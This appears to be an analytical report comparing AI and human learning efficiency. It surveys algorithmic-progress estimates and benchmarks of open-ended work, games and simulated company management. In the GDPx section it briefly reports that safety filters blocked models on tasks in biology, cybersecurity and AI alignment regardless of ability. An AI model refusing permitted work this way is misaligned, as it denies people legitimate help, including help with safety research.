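They grant that they picked a case in which the stubborn people were right, and that it is hard to tell a delusion from an idea ahead of its time before the results are in. LeConte and Kelvin were human too, so the example contrasts two ways of thinking more than it contrasts people with machines. Training on past text also doesn't stop an agent from proposing an experiment, running it and using the result. When OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, they went against an assumption that specialists had long trusted, much as the Wrights did, though a manager has to spend the company's money to test an unpopular theory.

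### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A common objection is that comparing a newborn with an untrained model is unfair, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the newborn. Perhaps evolution should count as the human equivalent of pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text.

The genome is too small for evolution to have given people anything like a trained model's store of knowledge. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. For a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. The genome is more comparable to the code that developers write to build and train a model, which is also small.

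However, 750 megabytes is plenty of room for an excellent learning method, a set of rewards and some useful expectations about faces and falling objects. Evolution had an enormous number of lifetimes to produce them.

Sutskever therefore looks at skills that people did not evolve to perform. He accepts that evolution probably prepared people well for seeing, hearing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours, but Sutskever thinks his own eyesight was already good enough for driving when he was five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that explanation, yet people learn them well, so he infers that people have better learning methods than current AI. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mathematicians may be using abilities that evolved for navigation or language.

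His argument fits management less well than mathematics. Pricing and cash flow are recent, but people have always formed alliances, competed for status and tried to work out who is lying. If evolution helped with anything beyond the senses and movement, it probably helped with these social skills. An AI manager has to learn them second-hand from what people have written about one another, though there is a great deal of such writing.

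The objection explains why people are efficient, but an employer choosing between two managers has no reason to discount that efficiency because it evolved. Evolution matters more to the claim that the gap is permanent. If what evolution found fits in the genome's 750 megabytes, researchers could conceivably find it too. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the brain's core learning method would fill only a handful of scientific papers, and that computers would be running it at scale within ten years of its publication. The stated confidence is "at least 10%", which seems about as much as the genome argument can support, because a short answer can take a very long time to find.

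### Does inefficiency limit performance?

Even if the efficiency claim is entirely right, the money and energy spent on training are spread over every job the model does. A training run that costs $1 billion adds $1 to the cost of each job if the model does a billion jobs. If training were ten times more wasteful, it would add $10 per job, which would still hardly matter for a job worth $500.

Copies of a model could also pool what they learn. Patel imagines many copies, each learning a different job and feeding its lessons back into the model, which people cannot do because they cannot merge their minds. If a new employee becomes useful after six months and an AI needs a thousand times as much experience, the AI needs 500 years of it, which 6,000 copies could gather in a month. This would work only if the jobs were similar enough for the lessons to carry over and the employers agreed to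 share them. Many would refuse, because a supermarket, for example, does not want its pricing lessons in a model that its rival also rents.

Having more workers may not make up for a lack of ability, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a different model, which separates the share of tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of computation. When tasks depend on one another, doing some of them more efficiently eventually stops helping, because the project can't be finished without the rest. A company would have the same problem if its AI could write a thousand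 marketing plans an hour but could not settle a quarrel between two department heads.

Developers can also let a model use more computation while it is working. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and can try several approaches and compare them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a way to improve a model after training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning was as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

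Generating many answers helps more when there is a way to check them. If each attempt at a proof has a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that works, and a proof checker will identify it. If the same model writes 20 plans for entering the French market, each also with a 10 per cent chance of success, the company still has to choose one, and choosing at random leaves its chance at 10 per cent.

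METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, describes a related limit in research tasks. Agents outperform people when both have a small budget but fall behind when both have a large one, because agents stop benefiting from a larger budget sooner than people do. METR bases this on tests from 2024 and 2025 and expects it to stop being true at some point.

### How fast is the gap shrinking?

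Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed for training halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a later study of where those gains came from, converts this to a factor of 2.83 per year. Ten halvings divide a number by 1,024, so a thousandfold gap would close in:

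10 × 8 months = 80 months, or about 6.7 years

The newest estimate, which Tadepalli published in October 2026, is slightly slower. It puts the growth of efficiency at 0.92 log points per year, a factor of e^0.92 or about 2.5, which means one halving every nine months. The time needed becomes:

ln(1,000) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 7.5 years

Tadepalli's range of 0.42 to 2.02 would make it anything from 3.4 to 16 years.

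This figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. That suits Tadepalli's purpose of working out how much AI research a given stock of chips can do, but it is the wrong quantity for a gap in training. The other three estimates, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, concern training. Their simple average of 0.67 gives about ten years.

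Other estimates differ much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how quickly developers can reduce the computation needed for a capability that some model already has. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that better algorithms make models about three times cheaper to run each year.

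Other figures are much lower. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) studied a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, with the training text and model size held constant. Byrnes estimated how much the core learning methods have improved since 2018, excluding gains from better data and hardware-specific engineering.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
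|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Training, to match an existing capability | 60× | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data | 10× | 3 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Algorithms for modern models | 6× | 3.9 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model | 3× | 6.3 |
| Tadepalli | Mixture of running and training | 2.5× | 7.5 |
| Gundlach | Training a small model on fixed text | 1.6× | 15 |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods only | 1.3× | 26 |

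The spread is so wide partly because catching up is easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. Developers can't use this method to catch up on an ability that no model has yet, and managing a company well may be such an ability.

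Most of the higher estimates also count better training text as progress. The cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Developers can buy or generate better text about science, but better text about how a particular company works has to come from that company.

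The size of the training run also matters, because the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale. Ho puts that advantage at 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards only bought more chips would therefore seem to have made steady algorithmic progress. This effect may account for most of the algorithmic progress that researchers have measured. In Tadepalli's summary of the evidence, innovations between 2012 and 2023 made training 6,930 times more efficient, but only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise attributes the best models' progress mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in computation. Algorithmic improvements that developers share contributed a factor of 7.5, although private methods can make one developer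 up to 61 times more efficient than another.

Still, some recent gains are large. In September 2026 the start-up Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, as it reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. That is roughly half of what GPT-3 took, and about a seventh of the middle estimate for a human brain over 30 years. If that estimate is right, training a good text predictor already takes less computation than a brain uses in those 30 years, and the remaining gap is between predicting text and doing a person's work.

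The answer of 7.5 years therefore depends on several assumptions. It assumes a thousandfold gap, which is close to the middle estimate for the largest 2026 models. The low estimate for the brain gives a 130,000-fold gap, which would take about 13 years to close, and the high estimate gives a 13-fold gap, which would take about 3. The answer also assumes that performance stays fixed. After 7.5 years, a developer could train the equal of today's largest model with only as much computation as a person uses, but it would still have today's weaknesses. In practice, developers use the computation they save to train more capable models, and they increase their total computation every year.

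The calculation also leaves out data. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) shows that computation can replace some of it. The company trained a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total on 100 million tokens, and got results that would normally take a billion. That is a tenfold gain, but a frontier model learns from more than 100,000 times as many words as a child does.

The rate itself may change if AI takes over the research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort has produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. If that number stays above 1 and AI learns new research tasks fast enough, progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations.

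### Experience that money cannot buy

Even if developers closed the gap in computation completely, a sceptic could still argue that every organisation is unique and keeps changing, and that no amount of computation will produce more experience of that organisation. Felin and Holweg make a similar point when they describe some decisions as too rare and uncertain for algorithms that work from existing data.

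Hiring shows how serious the shortage is. Suppose half of a firm's senior appointments work out, and a new interview method would raise that to 60 per cent. The firm would need about 100 appointments to distinguish the improvement from chance at two standard errors. At five appointments a year, that would take 20 years, and the firm would have changed substantially in that time.

Human managers face the same shortage, but they cope because they bring knowledge from elsewhere and learn a lot from each case. The sceptic therefore has to show that AI cannot do this too.

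The main reason to think current methods can close the gap is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The model can do this because its output depends on all the text in its context, and training rewards it for using patterns from earlier in a document to predict later text.

A learner with good general knowledge can draw strong conclusions from a few local facts. Suppose a company loses its largest customer, and experience of other firms suggests that price is three times as likely to be the reason as poor support. The manager then finds two independent complaints about support, each four times as likely if support was to blame than if price was. The odds that support was the reason rise from 1:3 to 16:3, a probability of 84 per cent. Only the two complaints came from the company. The rest is general knowledge,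 and a frontier model has read far more about other companies than any manager has.

The sceptic's case is stronger for decisions that have no useful precedent, where nobody can say whether the starting odds should be 1:3 or 3:1. The complaints also have to reach the model, whereas a human manager might hear one in the lift.

In-context learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context. Byrnes thinks the techniques that let models handle longer texts have been very important, though he cannot say how important. Even so, fifty employees who each write 2,000 words a day produce about 130,000 tokens a day, which would fill a million-token context in eight working days. The scaffold has to store the rest and retrieve what is relevant, or the agent has to keep notes. Notes work well for facts such as the date a lease ends, but less well for things that an experienced manager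 knows and has never put into words. An agent may also not write down the odd remark that turns out to matter six months later.

The agent could also practise on a simulated company, where it might go through 10,000 bad years before facing a real one, using only computation. The Wright brothers tested wings cheaply and safely in a wind tunnel, where the air obeyed the same laws as the air outside. Simulated customers, however, follow the rules their designer wrote. If the designer assumed that customers leave over price, the agent will learn to cut prices. To find out that real customers leave over poor support, it would have to lose some of them, which would take at least as long as it takes a human manager.

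## Where do current systems still fall short on open-ended work?

A manager with only a few lost customers to study has to learn a lot from each one. The best AI now learns small, well-defined games from as little experience as most people need. On ordinary office work, it still makes mistakes that an employer would not accept, though far fewer than a year ago.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games need no language or outside knowledge, so training on huge amounts of internet text gives a model little help.

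ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People solved every game, but not everyone who tried a game solved it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players for one game. Six finished all seven levels and one finished none.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because a program that presses every button will sometimes win without having understood anything. The Decoder describes the scoring at launch, which squares the ratio of human to AI actions:

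score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that figure is 20 and an AI takes 40 actions, the AI scores 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 4 per cent. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer does not lower a model's score.

When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent, both in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize ran it in a scaffold that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely reported jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent, which TNW had also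 reported, compares results from two different scaffolds.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. But with the better scaffold, on 96 per cent of levels GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used 51.7 per cent fewer. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and planned its moves from them, much as Tsividis's program did, though no designer had built this method into GPT-6 Astra.

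These results are strong evidence against one part of the efficiency claim, because they show that a trained frontier model can learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than an ordinary player needs. Training the model still takes far more data than a person needs. ARC Prize cautions that the games are a poor imitation of the real world because they have fixed rules, no randomness and definite goals.

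Strong human players still have a large lead over AI models in Slay the Spire, a longer game with more to plan, in which the player builds a deck of cards over a series of fights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20 per cent, against an estimated 85 per cent for top human players. The game is nearly ten years old, so models have trained on a lot of text about it. Epoch AI therefore tested models on the sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of games at the hardest setting, where top players win about 95 per cent. This higher score does not mean that the model plays better with less prior information about the game, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's.

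### Paid projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, across 23 fields. An agent's score is the share of projects where people judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Of the failures, 45.6 per cent were below professional standard and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed.

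*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The professionals' own work sets the standard, so they score 100 per cent by definition. This presumably overstates human performance a little, since any freelancer who failed to deliver would have left no work to compare.

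Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his job to AI, but it failed at all the tasks he set. In October Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without help.

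Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. At 65 per cent, somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35 per cent may also be the hardest part. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that anyone could run.

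The November update used six newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of overall capability.

Two features of the test make AI look less capable than it otherwise might. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. If Epoch removes each task that AI masters, the average score will understate how much of the job AI can do. The models were also judged against a standard for finished work, although they had only one attempt and no colleague to ask. A new employee might not reach 100 per cent under those conditions either.

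Specialist work is harder still. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx with 14 specialised partners, using 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. When it launched on 1 November, the best model scored 12 per cent. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4 per cent (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Models lost some points because safety filters blocked certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, whether or not the models could do them.

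### A faulty setting mistaken for a finding

One of Epoch AI's examples shows how a capable model can fail at research. GPT-6 Astra was running a small pilot experiment to evaluate other AI models. It had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce in each run. If the budget is too small, a reasoning model runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer and returns nothing.

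GPT-6 Astra set the budget too low, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Such a mistake can change a result substantially. Suppose that in 100 runs a model returns 22 blanks and 78 answers, of which 70 are correct. It scores 70 per cent if the blanks count as failures and about 90 per cent if they are excluded. Neither figure is reliable, because the questions that use up the budget are probably the hardest. A model that reasons at length would also score worse than a hasty one, so the experiment could rank the two in the wrong order.

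The program ran, so no error message would have revealed the problem. The count of 22 per cent may well have been accurate, but the explanation for it was wrong. An experienced researcher would find so many blanks suspicious, open a few, notice that they all stopped at the limit, and repeat the runs with a higher one. GPT-6 Astra could surely have taken each of those steps if asked, but it did not look for a fault in its own set-up.

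People who test AI routinely check whether the set-up is holding a system back. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists "sufficient token budget" among the things staff verify before publishing a score. People still mistake a difference in set-up for a difference in ability, as the press did when it compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. A manager who cuts the sales team and then reports that demand has fallen makes the same mistake, and nobody could correct it from the sales figures alone.

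### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, defining length as the time a human expert takes. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the same tasks as the AI under mostly the same conditions. Then it fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

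The horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. Four doublings from GPT-5's horizon would bring it to about 36 hours by December 2026. METR's older task set has too few long tasks to confirm this, and since May 2026 METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's newest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

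Even so, METR now rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". The new rating seems inconsistent with a complete lack of useful designs, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

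The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

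METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks instead at how coding agents perform inside the company. Without help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). GPT-5, released more than a year earlier, did about as well on METR's tidy tasks of similar length.

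TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), isolates judgement. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and is scored on how often it agrees with experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would average 50 per cent, but would match or beat the best model's score about 4 per cent of the time. Testing several models also made it likelier that one would score well by luck.

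When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test had only 92 pairs, so a score a few points below 50 per cent does not necessarily mean that the model has bad taste. But although AI improved at nearly everything else that year, these results show no improvement on this test.

| Test | Human result | Earlier AI result | Later AI result |
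|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | People solved every game | Below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | Professionals' work is the standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPx | Not a comparison with people | 12% (1 November 2026) | 19.3% (26 November 2026) |
| TASTE | About 77% | 60% (August 2026) | Around 50% or lower (November 2026) |

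### Does it matter whether an answer can be checked?

AI's results in mathematics are much stronger. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude passed the Lean and Mathlib communities' checks, and OpenAI's models proved the Kakeya conjecture. GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It seems odd that AI can do this but still misread a batch of blank answers.

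In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to adapt more slowly.

Automatic checks help after training as well as during it, because people can use them to keep the successes and discard the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release. The model solved or made progress on fewer than 400 of them. That is an impressive result in mathematics, but a manager who got only one decision in ten right would bankrupt the company.

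Even in mathematics, checking is not always automatic. The Xena Project reported that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with code that a proof checker could run. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

But checkable answers only partly explain where AI is strong. A program can check whether a player has won Slay the Spire, yet the best model wins far less often than top players at the hardest setting. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were as easy to check in March, when models scored below 1 per cent, as they are now. Inside OpenAI, agents handle 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model, even though code is usually easier to test than a judgement about whether a training run is going well. Easy checking makes progress more likely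 but does not guarantee it, and models have made progress on the Remote Labor Index without it.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that checkability is a matter of degree and that the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks, only more slowly. Tasks can be hard to check because checking is expensive or because it is slow. If an expert charges $50 to grade a freelance project, a million grades would cost $50 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the grading would cost about half of one per cent of that. But if the result of a decision takes a year to appear, spending more won't produce it next week. Developers can probably use money to improve AI's slides and reports more easily than its company strategy.

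If that is right, rapid improvement on the Remote Labor Index weakens the idea that AI needs an automatic grader. It is weaker evidence about decisions whose results take years to arrive, since almost everything in the index can be judged much sooner.

### Poor scaffolds, missing context or fussy graders?

Some of the apparent weakness may come from how people use or test the models. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score by more than 37 points with no change to the model. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent in the better scaffold, compared with 62.7 per cent at maximum effort in the standard one.

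A better scaffold might also have helped in the pilot experiment, for example by having a second agent review every surprising result. It is less clear how one would help with TASTE, where the model only has to read two proposals and choose. If scaffolds were the main problem, we would expect sudden jumps when someone found a better one, and the ARC-AGI-3 result looks like such a jump. Steady gains across successive models are better evidence that the models themselves are improving.

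Missing context is a more general problem. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as work a newcomer could do in two hours, because someone who knows the project well would be faster. But Epoch AI gave the models about as much background as a new employee gets, and in the graphic design task it supplied many examples of its style. Fable 5.1 still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while one of Epoch AI's designers made a clean, simple one, though the designer had the advantage of knowing the institute. In the pilot experiment, however, GPT-6 Astra had chosen the faulty budget itself, so it already had the fact it needed.

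The large gains on the Remote Labor Index, where agents work from a client's project materials, suggest that missing context is only part of the problem. A more capable model doesn't automatically know more about a particular employer. If missing context were the whole problem, new models given the same documents should improve little, unless they got better at using them.

AI's apparent shortcomings may also just reflect graders' preferences. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless. After he complained, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said about the poem. The model fixed each problem in minutes but had identified none of them itself. Mollick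 could not tell whether to blame a difference in taste, his own instructions or the model.

Readers without a professional interest may be easier to please. Todd cites a New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI-written text to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

In TASTE, the experts' disagreements allow a rough check on this explanation. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it 87 per cent of the time. Two experts would then agree with each other about 77 per cent of the time:

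0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

A model that agreed with one such expert 60 per cent of the time would pick the better proposal about 64 per cent of the time. Noisy labels would therefore somewhat understate its ability, but it would still be far behind the experts' 87 per cent. The calculation fails if the experts share a preference for fashionable ideas that is unrelated to quality. The test would then measure how well a model predicts that preference, and only carrying out the research would show who was right.

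The fast improvement in scores counts against the idea that graders simply dislike AI's work, because a fixed dislike would have kept the scores low. But scores may have risen because developers taught models what graders like. An employer choosing a strategy should care whether the work got better or only became more appealing to graders, though one buying a brochure may not.

### How quickly is the lag closing?

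Todd's main argument is that AI can be worse at a task and still be improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In one of his examples, models score more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent by November.

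The Remote Labor Index gives this view its best support. The score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in just over a year, a 27-fold increase in the odds, from about 1:39 to 0.7:1. Another increase of that size would take the score to about 95 per cent by the end of 2027. Two results are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones AI can already do. But if AI cannot do this kind of work, the score should stop rising soon.

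Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much more sceptical conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time at each company with an estimate based on METR's measurements and Epoch AI's capability index. The estimate is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Those ratios are large, but they are compatible with Todd's estimate of the lag. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months, and a 41-fold gap is about 21 months. Naam and Todd could both be right about the size of the gap today and still disagree about whether it will close.

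Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If the horizon for real work doubled every eight months, it would take 40 months to grow 33-fold, and by then the benchmark horizon would be much further ahead. The "growing chasm" would then be real even though AI was improving quickly on both kinds of task. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and companies may give their agents harder work as the agents improve.

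The case that the lag is closing is weakest for judgements like those in TASTE, where newer models have done no better. Todd accepts that research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities, but he points to another benchmark where scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. In that benchmark, models design experiments, and better designs need less computation to reach the same result. It grades experiments by their results within days or weeks, while TASTE compares a model's opinion with an expert's. Models could be getting better at designing experiments whose value soon becomes clear without getting better at recognising a good research programme that would take five years to produce useful results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

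## How well does AI run a simulated organisation?

A real strategy may take five years to produce results, but a simulation can cover five years in an afternoon. Researchers can restart the same company as often as they like, and a computer scores the results. The best models have kept simulated organisations going for years and have usually beaten people who tried the same task, but they are also erratic. In CEO-Bench, the simulated software company described earlier, every model earned less than a short program that never changes its prices.

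### How the company makes and loses money

Chen and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, released CEO-Bench in June 2026 and revised its results in July. The market contains 26 groups of customers, both individuals and businesses, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover some of them. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum standard of quality, and expects more quality at a higher price. The agent sees none of these numbers. The simulator calculates:

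satisfaction = quality experienced − quality expected at that price

A customer subscribes if the result is positive for at least one plan, and picks the plan where it is largest. Every 30 days, when the bill arrives, the customer compares the plans again and may switch or cancel. The quality a customer experiences depends on how good the product is and on breakdowns, unanswered support requests, usage limits and the number of advertisements.

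The company earns money from subscriptions and advertisements. It pays for servers, computing, support, product development, research and its own advertising. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy.

Product development has diminishing returns. When the agent improves the product for one customer group, the daily gain in quality is proportional to:

ln(1 + daily spending ÷ $5,000)

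Doubling spending from $6,000 to $12,000 a day raises the daily gain in quality by only 55 per cent, so spending steadily improves quality more than spending the same total in a late rush.

Most decisions affect costs sooner than income. If the agent halves its support budget, it saves money the same day. Unanswered requests then pile up and lower the quality customers experience, but a customer who paid yesterday won't reconsider for another 29 days. When unhappy customers do cancel, they damage the company's reputation, and each advertising dollar brings in fewer new customers. By the time the agent notices that fall, it has made several more weeks of decisions. A rival's new product or a weaker economy could also have caused the same fall.

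Good decisions can look bad for weeks. By day 30 of its best run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had spent the company's $1 million down to about $626,000. An agent that judged the plan by that first month would have dropped it, but Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million.

### Forty-eight companies

Chen and colleagues had 16 models each run a simulated company three times. Of the 48 companies, 25 went bankrupt. Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the original $1 million. The models all predate autumn 2026, so the results don't include GPT-6 or Fable 5.2.

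The published ranking uses each model's best run. The average across runs is much lower, and it would matter more to anyone hiring a manager or betting on one. The table shows averages, with a bankruptcy counted as zero, and gives a range where the published results are not enough to calculate an exact figure.

| Manager | Best final cash | Bankruptcies | Average final cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | $4.2–8.4 million |
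| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | $3.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | None in its best version | Not comparable |

Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three companies went bankrupt around day 190, although its best run makes it look almost as good as Fable 5. The average survival times imply that Fable 5's failed company lasted until about day 385 and Opus 4.8's until day 134. Opus 4.8 may well have lost money on average, although it is one of only three models that made money in any run.

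Luck in the market explains little of this variation. Every run used the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's chance events, so market research revealed new customer groups in the same order each time. The differences must have started mostly with the models' own choices, and an early choice affects everything after it.

The three successful models also managed their companies differently. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest, then let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of the run and left its cash unspent. Fable 5 served fewer customers but kept them into the final week, and was still revising its plans late in the run.

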